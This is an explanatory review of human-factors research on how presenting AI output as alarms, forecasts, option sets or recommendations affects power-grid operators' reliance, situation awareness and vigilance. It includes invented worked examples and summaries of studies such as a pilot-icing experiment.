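# How the presentation of AI output affects operators' reliance and situation awareness in supervisory control

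## What does a supervising operator do, and what forms can AI output take?

In supervisory control, a person monitors a largely automatic process through displays and intervenes when needed, as operators of power grids, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and aircraft do. Their software has supplied measurements and alarms for decades, and it increasingly supplies forecasts and advice too, whether from fixed rules, an optimisation program or a language model. The software can present the same finding, for example that a transmission line could soon overheat, as a warning, a prediction, a list of possible actions or a single instruction to approve. These forms differ in how much of the thinking they leave to the operator. For more than thirty years, human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, have examined how the choice of form affects operators, including how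 readily they follow the software, how much they still know about the system they run, and how they cope when the software is wrong or stops working.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) distinguishes a strict and a loose sense of supervisory control. In the strict sense, a computer closes the control loop by itself, reading sensors, moving the equipment and reading the sensors again. The person sets the starting conditions and occasionally adjusts them. An autopilot works this way. In the loose sense, the computer condenses data for display and works out detailed control actions from the operator's commands. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

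Running an electricity grid is closer to the loose sense of supervisory control. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a small amount of true feedback control, such as the system that adjusts the output of power stations to keep supply equal to demand. People carry out most other control actions, often by phoning field crews and other control centres. Grid operators therefore still make many decisions that software could take over.

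### A shift in a transmission control room

In a mid-sized transmission control room, a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor face a wall-sized diagram of the network. About 180 companies in North America run transmission equipment this way. Eighteen reliability coordinators each monitor a whole region and have the authority to give these companies orders.

Even a small or mid-sized power company collects thousands of measurements from its substations every few seconds, including voltages, power flows, and whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. Alarms flag some of these, typically a value past its limit or a breaker that has changed position. Operators have a saying about the result: "Too much data and not enough information" (Greitzer and Podmore, 2008, *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*).

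Contingency analysis, the main tool for turning the data into information, simulates what would happen if a given line, transformer or generator failed. First, a program called a state estimator fits the raw measurements into one consistent model of the grid. The contingency analysis then removes one piece of equipment from the model, recalculates every flow and voltage, notes any limits that would be broken, puts the equipment back and removes the next. Engineers call these cases the *n* − 1 set, where *n* is the number of components in service. They add some plausible double failures, such as the loss of two lines on the same towers. One run may cover more than 9,000 cases for a territory as large as the western grid of the United States. The software labels a case "harmful" if it would load some piece of equipment above 100% of its rating, and "potentially harmful" if the highest load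 would be between 95% and 100%.

Contingency analysis calculates the grid's condition after it has settled, so it cannot show whether the grid would survive the swings before that point. It also generally does not follow a cascade, in which the first overloaded line trips and its load shifts to others. Its accuracy depends on the model showing every breaker in its true position. When the calculation for a case finds no solution, operators treat that as a possible voltage collapse and usually phone an engineer, who works out whether the problem is in the grid or only in the model.

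Operators must review these results on a schedule. NERC's *Transmission Operations*, a mandatory standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, requires each company to ensure that present and potential conditions are assessed at least once every 30 minutes. Most companies do this every five minutes, according to Anderson and colleagues, which leaves time to repair the model if a program fails. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), guidance on how to document this work, describes the assessment as a person weighing what the tools have produced. On that reading, a finished software run is not yet an assessment. However, the evidence NERC accepts includes dated computer logs and checklists, which can prove that an assessment took place without showing how much thought went into it.

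If the assessment shows a breach of an operating limit, the company must start its plan to end the breach. A stricter rule applies to limits whose breach could cause instability or a cascading blackout across a wide area. Each of these limits has its own maximum time, usually 15 minutes, within which operators must bring the grid back inside the limit by any means available, including cutting power to customers.

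Much of this work concerns failures that have not happened. After a windstorm hit Ohio in June 2022 and disabled dozens of lines and substations, the operators studied the effects of further losses and called for 500 megawatts (MW) of customer demand to be shed in advance to prevent a cascade. Anderson and colleagues count that as a success. Operators ordinarily try cheaper measures first. They switch equipment or adjust voltage settings, which costs nothing, then pay to change which power stations run, and shed load only when those measures have failed.

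### How experienced operators decide

In the recognition-primed decision model, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed from the way firefighters choose, an expert recognises a situation as a familiar kind, and a plausible action comes to mind with it. The expert then imagines carrying out that action and, if it would fail, considers another. Experienced operators seldom list the alternatives, score them and take the best, as in a textbook decision.

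Greitzer and Podmore applied this model to grid operation. An operator notices cues, such as an alarm, an odd flow and a call from a neighbouring control room, and recognises a pattern in them, such as "one more line failure would start a cascade". The operator uses the pattern to build a story of what is happening and what will follow. They then recall an action script that fits the story and test it by mental simulation before using it. Throughout, they make small checks, such as whether the power entering a substation equals the power leaving it, or whether the breaker is really open on a line that shows zero flow.

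Anderson and colleagues work through a case on a training model in which three lines run in parallel between two substations. One is out of service and the other two are each near 70% of their limit. The operator imagines losing one of them and estimates that the remaining line would carry 140% of its limit, trip at once, and perhaps start a blackout. Having already identified the problem, the operator opens the contingency analysis display, which gives a more precise load of 134.8%.

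That division of labour is typical. Experienced operators can usually tell which way a control action will push a voltage or a flow, but in an unusual state of the grid they find it very hard to say by how much. When there is no time to run the tools, Greitzer and Podmore write, operators change the system a little, watch the result and change it again, or they talk the problem over with each other. This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 2008 study applied its model to only one restoration exercise, scripted by industry experts, and according to the 2024 report, few citable sources exist on how operators use their tools.

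If this account is right, it matters a good deal for the design of advice. Operators use the tools it describes to test ideas they already have, whereas a recommendation gives them the software's idea to test.

### The four stages of automation

The most widely used classification of such software comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides the work a machine can take over into four classes, which roughly follow the steps a person takes to deal with a problem.

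Information acquisition means gathering and filtering data, as telemetry and alarms do in the control room. Information analysis combines the data into a judgement about the present or a prediction, as contingency analysis does. Decision and action selection means working out what to do, and action implementation means doing it, for instance by sending the signal that opens a breaker.

Within each stage, automation can range from none to full, and these gradations are called levels. At a low level of information acquisition, the operator pages through substation diagrams looking for problems. At a higher level, the software highlights values close to a limit, and at a still higher level it hides the rest. In action selection, software at a low level lists everything the operator could do. At successively higher levels, it offers a short list, makes a single suggestion, makes a suggestion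 that takes effect unless someone objects, and finally chooses without asking. One system can have different levels of automation in different stages. For example, a present-day control room with contingency analysis has a great deal of automation in the first two stages and little in the third.

Studies that compare systems often rank them by degree of automation, where a later stage or a higher level counts as more. This only puts systems in order, and there is no agreed way to order some pairs. For example, one system may diagnose faults fully automatically and leave the remedy to the operator, while another automates only part of the diagnosis but suggests a remedy.

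Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose stages and levels chiefly by their effects on human performance, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong actions. They reasoned that automation changes what people do and can give them new work, such as coordinating with the machine. For the form of output, the most important division is between the second stage and the third. Output up to the second stage is information-only (a status display in older studies). It reports, integrates or forecasts the state of the system without naming an action. Output from the third stage on can be a recommendation, which names an action for the operator to take or approve (a command display in older studies), or an option set, which shows several possible actions with their expected effects.

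### One overload in five forms

An invented case makes the differences concrete. Two lines, A and B, carry power from northern power stations to a city in the south. It is twenty to four on a hot afternoon. Line A has a rating of 400 MW and carries 288 MW, or 72%. Line B carries 320 MW. If B failed, its power would spread over the remaining routes, and half of it would land on A. Engineers call that fraction the line outage distribution factor. The load on A after the failure would be

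288 + 0.5 × 320 = 448 MW,

which is 112% of its rating. Nothing is wrong at the moment. But one ordinary failure would overload Line A, so the operator has to deal with it now. Assume that a cascade is not in prospect, so that the 15-minute limit does not apply.

The simplest way to present this is as an alarm. A red row appears in a list, reading "Line A, 112%, loss of Line B". The row comes from a full contingency analysis, but the screen shows only the result. The alarm shows the operator where to look. The operator still has to check that the figure is real, find the cause, judge how long the condition will last, think of a remedy, and test it.

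An integrated forecast puts more of this on one display. It shows that line A is at 72% and would go to 112% if line B failed. With demand for air conditioning rising, the second figure is forecast to reach 118% by 5:30 p.m., then fall below 100% at about 9 p.m. A map shows power from the northern stations concentrating on the two lines. The operator no longer has to piece the situation together or project it forward, but must still decide whether and how to act. Like the alarm, the forecast is information-only output.

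With an option set the software moves into action selection:

| Action | Load on Line A if Line B fails | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open Line D, so that power takes another route | 99% | One substation loses its backup supply |
| Move 110 MW of generation from the north to a plant in the city | 98% | Higher fuel cost |
| Disconnect 110 MW of customers in the city | 98% | Part of the city goes dark |

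The table cannot settle which option is best, so the operator still has to compare them, for example by judging how much extra fuel a backup supply is worth on an afternoon when thunderstorms are likely. A less obvious task is noticing options the table leaves out, such as bringing in power from a neighbouring area. People who normally consider one action at a time may find a table of three either a nuisance or a useful check on their first idea.

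A recommendation shows only the second row of the table, which is to raise the city plant by 110 MW and lower the northern stations by the same amount, with buttons to accept or reject it. The operator has only one proposal to judge, but judging it properly requires most of the information that the forecast and the option set would have shown, which the operator now has to find. Designers can provide some of this information beside the recommendation through transparency, which means showing what the software is doing and why, what outcome it predicts, and with what confidence.

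In the last form, the software will carry out the same shift of generation in five minutes unless the operator presses a stop button. Automation now covers all four stages. The operator ought to do the same thinking as with the recommendation, but within a time limit, and the shift now goes ahead by default. An operator who is on the phone or undecided has in effect agreed to it. For decisions like this one, the form is fairly far from current North American practice, in which operators generally submit their proposed actions to the reliability coordinator for approval.

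The later forms are attractive partly because they are expected to lower workload, the mental demand of the task. The drawback may appear when the software stops working and the operator has to find a remedy unaided. Researchers call how well the operator then performs "return-to-manual performance."

### Situation awareness, reliance and their failures

All five forms could end with the same 110 MW moving from north to south, but they could leave the operator with very different situation awareness. The best-known definition of that term is Mica Endsley's, which *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations* (Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues, 2007) reviews alongside others. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. An operator can press "accept" without reaching any of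 them. At the first level, the operator knows that Line A is at 72%, that Line B is in service and that demand is climbing. At the second, the operator understands that the two lines depend on each other, so 72% leaves less margin than it seems to. At the third, the operator expects the margin to shrink until half past five.

Guttromson and colleagues side with critics of Endsley's definition of situation awareness, who object that it invites investigators to list what people failed to notice before an accident, even though nobody in the room could have seen those gaps at the time. They would rather ask how the situation made sense to the operators then, which is called sensemaking. Their example is the North American blackout of August 2003, when a state estimator at the coordinator for the Midwest was not running properly and nobody discovered it for several hours. The traditional remedy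 is to fix the estimator and the training, whereas the sensemaking remedy is to have instruments and people cross-check each other so that the next such inconsistency is discovered. The criticism is a useful guide for investigating accidents, but Endsley's three levels remain useful for experiments because each can become a question with a right answer.

The other terms describe what operators do with output, and they are easiest to see when the output is wrong. Suppose a smaller line, C, runs beside A and B. A crew disconnected it an hour ago for repairs, but the computer model still treats it as connected. With C out, 60% of B's power would land on A if B failed, so the true figure is 120%, not 112%. The recommended shift of 110 MW would lower it to 103.5% rather than the predicted 98%. The screen shows Line C in service but carrying no power, which is a clue to the error.

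Reliance means acting on the machine's output, or on the absence of output. It differs from trust, which is what the operator believes about the machine, and an operator who is short of time may follow a tool they distrust. Following the recommendation in the faulty case is over-reliance. If Line C really is in service and the operator rejects the advice because last month's was wrong, that is under-reliance. A missing flag can also mislead. Earlier in the afternoon, when A carried 232 MW and B 290 MW, the faulty model put the figure at 94%, just too low for a flag, but the true figure was 101.5%. An operator who did nothing because the list was empty was relying on the software as much as one who presses "accept".

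Automation bias is the tendency to let automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The operator who approves the shift without looking at Line C shows this bias, because the flow meter's zero reading was visible. Operators can also over-rely on automation without this bias. If the flow meter on Line C had also failed and kept displaying an ordinary value, a careful operator could have checked all the available evidence and still followed bad advice.

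An operator is complacent when they check a system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Judging complacency therefore requires someone to set a standard for how often to check. If breaker positions in the model are wrong once in ten years, an operator who rarely compares them with the measured flows is being sensible. If they are wrong every month and a mistake could black out part of a city, an operator who compares them only at the change of shift is complacent.

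Vigilance, by contrast, is the ability to keep detecting rare signals over a long period of monitoring. If a contingency analysis runs every five minutes, an operator receives 144 results in a twelve-hour shift. On a quiet night, perhaps only one contains anything new, and it may arrive at four in the morning. An operator who opens every result on time is not complacent but can still miss the row for Line A.

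## How are reliance, vigilance and situation awareness measured?

An experimenter needs a way to score what operators know to find out whether a recommendation leaves them knowing less than a forecast would. Four methods are common, and they often give different results. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic Controllers*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tried three of them on the same 12 air traffic controllers, who had an average of almost 19 years in the profession. The controllers guided simulated traffic through half-hour scenarios, and the experimenters used a different method in each scenario.

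### Questions, ratings and eye movements

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks about the system's state at that moment. The operator answers from memory, the simulation resumes, and the experimenter checks the answers against the true values. In the controllers' version, a laptop beeped, the traffic stopped, and the controller turned away from the radar to answer one question with a key press. Questions concerned either the present, such as which of two aircraft was lower, or the future, such as whether two aircraft would get in each other's way. To cover Endsley's three levels in order, one could ask the operator watching Line A how much power the line carries, which failure would overload it, and whether the margin will shrink over the next hour.

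SAGAT measures what operators remember, but not whether they know where to find information they haven't memorised. Durso and colleagues point out that a controller doesn't need to memorise a call sign that is always on the screen, but does need to know where to look for it. The questions may also change the operator's situation awareness, because someone who has just been asked about Line C will probably monitor it afterwards. SAGAT requires freezing the task while the operator answers, so it can't be used on a working power grid.

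The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) measures situation awareness without freezing the task. The screens stay on, the experimenter asks one question at a time, and the main score is how long the operator takes to answer. Durso and colleagues rang controllers on their ordinary landline, read out a question and timed the reply. An operator who knows the situation, or knows where to find the answer, replies quickly. But a busy operator with good awareness may still reply slowly, so the score partly reflects workload. Some versions let operators put off a question until they are ready, but the experimenter then measures awareness mostly during quiet moments.

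The timing of awareness questions can also distort a comparison between forms of output. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 92 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with different kinds of support. Most participants got their SPAM questions at about the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but those with an AI decision aid got theirs right after specific actions, when the relevant facts were presumably fresh in their minds. Any difference in measured awareness between the AI group and the rest could therefore come from the aid or from when the questions were asked.

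In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), the controllers rate themselves by putting a cross on each of four lines to show how much attention the traffic demanded, how much attention they had available, how well they understood the situation and how aware of it they felt. This takes a minute and works in a real control room. But people cannot report what they have failed to notice. An operator who accepted the 110 MW shift without seeing the zero reading on Line C would probably feel well informed.

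Eye tracking continuously records where operators look and for how long, without interrupting them. It can show that an operator never glanced at the Line C meter, but not whether an operator who did glance at it understood what a zero meant. The method therefore covers little beyond perception, the first level of situation awareness.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, rates SAGAT as the best supported of the four. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness between two conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, while SPAM's rate was 64%. Most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation, and SART ratings seem to follow confidence and workload instead. Eye tracking did a little better, correlating significantly with SAGAT or a variant in four of the ten studies that compared them. However, the detection rates for SAGAT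 and SPAM come from reviews by Endsley, who devised SAGAT. The standard in those reviews is also generous, because a method counts as successful whenever it confirms what the researchers expected.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, found only a moderate association between situation awareness and performance. In the controllers' experiment, those who answered questions about the future well had fewer control actions outstanding at the end of a scenario, but those who answered questions about the present well had more. Twelve people are too few to establish whether this pattern holds generally, but it is a good reason to report the levels of awareness separately, because a single total score would have hidden it.

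### Detecting rare signals on a long watch

A vigilance test measures the hit rate, which is the share of real signals that the operator reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the operator reports as signals. The hit rate alone would be misleading, because an operator who reported every case would score 100%.

Signal detection theory combines the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F into a measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of reluctance to report, the criterion c:

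d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. If d′ is 0, the operator reports the same proportion of harmless cases as of real signals. A higher c means the operator wants stronger evidence before reporting anything.

Suppose two operators start a night shift equally alert, and both catch fewer signals by the end of it. (The numbers are invented.)

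| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both operators, first two hours | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Operator P, last two hours | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Operator Q, last two hours | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

P's and Q's hit rates fell by the same amount, but for different reasons. P can still tell signals from harmless cases as well as before but has become reluctant to report signals. Q has become worse at telling the two apart. A rest break might help Q, while P may only need a reminder of the consequences of a miss.

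P's reluctance may even be sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies this theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the best threshold as the odds against a signal, multiplied by the stakes in a harmless case and divided by the stakes in a real one. With one new problem among the 144 results of a twelve-hour shift, the odds against are 143 to 1. The operator should then demand very strong evidence, unless a real problem matters about 143 times as much as a harmless case, as it may well on a power grid.

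Rare signals also make vigilance hard to measure. With one signal per shift, the hit rate is either 0% or 100%, and z is infinite for both. The usual correction adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of signals, giving hit rates of 25% and 75%. This makes z finite, but a single signal is still very little evidence. Experimenters can pool many shifts, which is expensive, or add more signals, which makes the watch less like a real one with few signals.

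### One hundred decisions

Reliance is a behaviour, so researchers can observe it directly. Self-reports are a weak substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

The two kinds of mistake that matter most are omission errors, where the operator fails to deal with a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, where the operator takes a wrong action because the aid recommended it.

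Another invented example shows how these counts relate to the other measures of reliance. Two groups of operators each make 100 decisions about whether to shift generation away from a line. They study the raw measurements and record a first answer. Then they see the aid, which either recommends a shift or stays silent, and record a final answer. Silence counts as advice to do nothing. The aid is right for 80 of the 100 decisions. For ten it stays silent when a shift is needed, and for the other ten it recommends an unneeded shift.

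| First answer | Aid | Cases | Group A's final answer matches the aid | Group B's final answer matches the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Right | Wrongly silent | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrongly recommends a shift | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrongly silent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrongly recommends a shift | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | 100 | 88 | 88 |

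The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the aid's, and it is 88% for both groups. The switch rate is how often operators changed to the aid's answer when their first answer differed from it. Each group switched in 18 of 30 such cases, or 60%.

When the aid was wrongly silent, group A failed to act in six of ten cases and group B in seven. When the aid recommended a needless shift, group A followed it in six of ten cases and group B in nine. But five of the ten first answers in each set were already wrong, so the aid cannot have caused those mistakes. Excluding them, group A made one omission error and one commission error, and group B made two omission errors and four commission errors.

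Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) based two ratios on this reasoning in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance is how often people adopt correct advice after giving a wrong first answer. Group A does so in 16 of 20 cases (80%) and group B in 12 of 20 (60%). Relative self-reliance is how often people keep a correct first answer after receiving wrong advice. Group A does so in 8 of 10 cases (80%) and group B in 4 of 10 (40%). Both ratios exclude the 70 cases in which the aid confirmed the first answer, because it is impossible to tell whether the operators relied on the aid or on themselves.

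The first answers were right in 70 cases and the aid was right in 80. Group A finished with 84 right answers and group B with 76. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the aid together perform better than either does alone. Group A meets that standard, but group B does not, since it would have got more answers right by always following the aid.

One can also treat accepting advice as a detection task, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does, with accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. The measure d′ then shows how well a group distinguishes correct advice from wrong advice. Group A accepts 80% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.68. Group B accepts 60% of both, so its d′ is zero.

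*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes losses caused by following advice at the wrong overall rate from losses caused by failing to tell cases apart. If the screens held enough evidence to get every disagreement right, perfect operators would have switched 20 times and reached 90 right answers. The best possible total with only 18 switches is 88, so each group lost two right answers by switching too rarely. Group A lost another four by switching in the wrong cases, and group B lost another twelve.

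*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment where 57 people audited 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was wrong on six alerts, so a perfect auditor would have agreed with it 70% of the time. Agreement was similar in the two groups, at 86% for people who explored the software's reasoning on a dashboard and 89% for people who questioned a chatbot about it. But relative self-reliance was 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot.

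A single score for appropriate reliance can also mislead, because when an aid is usually right, anything that makes people follow its advice more often tends to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to advice raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

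The two ratios discard most of the data, so in the invented case one decision moves relative self-reliance by ten points. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing test items on which their model was wrong half the time, although its normal accuracy was 86%. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it made the aid far less accurate than any that would be installed in a control room.

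Researchers have not settled on one method either. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used these ratios and another ten used an older approach that counts every match with wrong advice as over-reliance. On the older count, group A over-relied in 12 of 20 cases (60%). By the reasoning behind the ratios, it did so in 2 of 10 (20%). Readers comparing over-reliance figures across papers need to know which count each paper used.

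The requirement for a first answer is the one that suits control rooms least. Twenty of the 22 studies collected answers before and after the advice, but an operator at work may see the recommendation before forming any view. Having to commit to an answer first could also make people more careful than usual. *Beyond AI advice* uses an unaided control group to estimate how often people accept advice when there are no first answers. If 60% of unaided people get a case right and 90% do so when they see correct advice, the advice changed the answers of 30% of people out of the 40% whose answers it could have changed, so the estimated acceptance rate is 75%. This method works for groups but cannot show which individuals relied on the advice.

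When an operator's decision is a quantity, such as how many megawatts to move, researchers often measure reliance with the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift their answer toward the AI's. If an operator plans to move 50 MW, sees advice to move 110 MW and settles on 80 MW, the weight is 0.5, because the answer shifted halfway to the AI's.

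### When there is nothing to accept

All these measures require advice that the operator can accept or reject, and information-only output gives none. For example, the forecast for Line A shows 112% if Line B fails. An operator who reads it and moves 110 MW may have relied on it, or may have worked out the overload from the line flows and only glanced at the forecast for confirmation. If the operator does nothing, they may distrust the forecast, or they may believe it and think the problem can wait.

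The formaldehyde plant's computer log records whether the operator adopted each recommendation. For procedures and process screens, it records only what the operator opened, which is weak evidence that the operator used the information. Amazu and colleagues also collected eye-tracking data, which can help a little by showing whether operators looked at the screen.

Researchers therefore have to infer reliance on information from what operators sample and what happens next. Greitzer, Dauenhauer and colleagues (2009) did this in *Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC*, with seven power system professionals and two new grid displays. Evaluators from two utilities reviewed screen recordings and debriefing transcripts. The measures included whether operators found the right cues, how long they took to build a correct account of the situation, whether they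 took the right action and whether it solved the problem. But a skilled operator could do well on all of these measures without any help from the display.

A fairer test would base every form of output on the same hidden error. In the Line C case, the forecast would be 112% instead of the true 120%, and the recommendation would be to move 110 MW, which is too little. The experimenter could count how often operators looked at the Line C meter and how often they moved enough power. A control group with neither aid would show how many operators get it wrong unaided. The experimenter should not count acceptances in one group and misjudgements in the other. An operator who moves 110 MW because of the wrong forecast has made the same mistake as one who accepts the recommendation, but this method would record only the second as over-reliance.

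### Three different failures

Studies of how operators cope with failure differ in what fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) raised this point in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), about an experiment with nuclear power plant crews. They also disputed how the experiment measured awareness. The failure in the experiment was a plant valve that did not close, while the crews' computerised procedure system kept working. Wickens and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the support system itself fails, either by disappearing or by giving wrong output.

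An aid can give wrong output while appearing to work normally. For example, it might recommend 110 MW because its model wrongly shows Line C in service, or fail to warn of a real overload. Omission errors, commission errors and relative self-reliance measure how well operators notice and handle such failures.

If the contingency analysis program crashes and the screen goes blank, operators know that they must work without it. This tests return-to-manual performance, which depends on whether they still understand the state of the grid and can still devise a remedy. Such a failure cannot be used to measure over-reliance, because there is no output to rely on.

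The plant can also fail while the aid works. For example, line B trips, and the aid reports it correctly and recommends a sound response. The useful measures in this case are how quickly and accurately the crew deals with the fault. Wickens and colleagues note that more automation could easily improve both, so they do not accept good performance in such a test as evidence that crews would cope if the aid failed.

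The same recommendation could therefore speed up the response when Line B trips, mislead operators when the model is wrong about Line C, and leave them short of practice when the program crashes. An average over the three would be hard to interpret. Experimenters also have to decide whether operators learn that the aid has stopped working. If the program stops but its last "all clear" stays on the screen, operators are looking at wrong output, and the test measures whether they notice.

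## What happens when operators get a recommended action instead of information?

Most experiments that compare information with recommendations use an aid that keeps working but is sometimes wrong. They usually find that both forms help when they are correct, and that a wrong recommendation does more harm than wrong information. Some experiments find otherwise, and the form that produces the most accurate decisions does not always leave operators best informed or with the most spare attention.

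### Status and command displays

Cockpit instruments can show either the aircraft's state or the action the pilot should take. If an aircraft is too low, the pointer on a status display drops to show that it is low, while the pointer on a command display rises to mean "climb". *Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems* (1992) describes an experiment in which people performed a flight control task while responding to one to four indicators of one type or the other. They did better with the status format when they had to report an indicator's state aloud, but neither format had an advantage when they had to correct the state by hand.

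The second result is a little surprising, since command displays are meant to prompt action. A likely reason is that the command saved people little thought, because getting from "too low" to "climb" takes almost none. If so, a recommendation should help most when it is hard to work out what to do about a known problem, as when an operator must find a way to relieve Line A.

In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had participants identify aircraft with an aid that gave some of them status information, some a recommendation and some both. All three kinds of help improved performance when the aid was right. When it was wrong, performance suffered least among participants who had only status information.

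### Ice on the wing or on the tail

The best-known comparison, by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), put professional pilots in a more dangerous situation. It was part of a research project on aircraft icing that Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*. Existing sensors mostly detected ice, not its effect on the aircraft. When a commuter aircraft rolled out of control and crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, its flight recorder was storing 96 measurements, but the crew had no display that turned them into a warning. The project's software was meant to work out from such measurements how badly ice was affecting the aircraft, and the team had to decide how to present the result to pilots.

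Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, and the two require nearly opposite responses. If a wing stalls (stops producing enough lift), the pilot should lower the nose and add power. If an iced tailplane stalls, the nose drops by itself, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps. Mistaking one for the other therefore makes the problem worse.

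This mistake is also easy to make. In the project's survey of regional airline pilots, 93% of the 386 respondents said they detected and diagnosed ice mainly by looking for it. But they cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit, and at night they may not see much of the wing either.

Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that reported where the ice was, and one had a command display that recommended what to do. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a motion simulator that reproduced the shaking real ice can cause in the airframe or controls. Eight approaches involved wing ice, eight tailplane ice and four no ice. The aid was right 70% of the time, so it made about six errors in 20 approaches.

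Both displays improved the pilots' handling of the ice when the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, for instance by stalling more often. Performance dropped more with the command display, and also more in unfamiliar icing conditions.

A wrong display led pilots into stalls that the unaided group avoided, even though all three groups could feel the shaking and read the ordinary instruments. Automation bias predicts this result. If pilots had ignored the aid whenever it conflicted with the other evidence, a wrong display would only have delayed them slightly. The status display also led pilots into stalls, so information-only output is not a safeguard in itself, because a pilot who believes a false report of wing ice will choose the wrong recovery even without a recommendation.

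The status display leaves the pilot one more chance to catch the error. A pilot who reads "wing" still has to work out how to respond to wing ice, and may notice while doing so that the shaking is in the control column, which suggests the tail. A pilot who reads "lower the nose" on the command display can skip that step and act at once, but loses this chance to notice the contradiction.

Time pressure makes a recommended action both more valuable and more dangerous. An aircraft on approach is low and slow, so a pilot who spends several seconds weighing the evidence may lose the height needed to recover. But a pilot with less time is also less likely to check a command against other evidence. Unfamiliar conditions have a similar effect. A pilot who has often dealt with wing ice knows how it feels and how to respond, so they can recognise a command that does not fit. Most pilots have much less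 experience with tailplane ice, so they have little to check the display against when they most need its help.

Bragg and colleagues therefore suggested that a command display may be preferable when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even though some of its commands will be wrong. They suggested that a status display may be more effective when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which display to use in a stall close to the ground, where the pilot must respond immediately and a wrong action would be very serious.

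Pilots would have needed a way to tell which commands to doubt, because knowing that an aid is correct 70% of the time does not help a pilot decide whether its current command is correct. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter say this partly explains why people use such aids badly, and they tested a display of the system's changing confidence as a remedy.

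### How accurate does the advice have to be?

Since a recommendation gains more when it is right and loses more when it is wrong, the better form depends on how often the aid is right. Suppose that pilots stalled at the following rates. (The numbers are invented, and only their order follows the icing experiment.)

| | Aid right | Aid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 30% | 30% |
| Status display | 15% | 40% |
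| Command display | 10% | 60% |

If the aid is right with probability *r*, the average stall rates are

status: 15*r* + 40(1 − *r*)

command: 10*r* + 60(1 − *r*)

At *r* = 0.7, the status display is better, with 22.5% against 25% for the command display. At 0.9, the command display is better, with 15% against 17.5%. The two are equal at 0.8. In general, they break even when the odds that the aid is right equal the ratio of the extra loss from a wrong command to the extra gain from a right one. Here that ratio is 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. With these numbers, the command display is worse than no aid if the aid is right less than 60% of the time, and the status display is worse than no aid if the aid is right less than 40% of the time.

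This calculation assumes that people respond to a wrong command in the same way however reliable the aid usually is. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) gives reason to doubt that. In a simulated battle, 18 participants chose which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit to attack it with. One aid organised the information needed for the choice. Three others also did some of the choosing, and their output ranged from a list of options to a single best choice. Each aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

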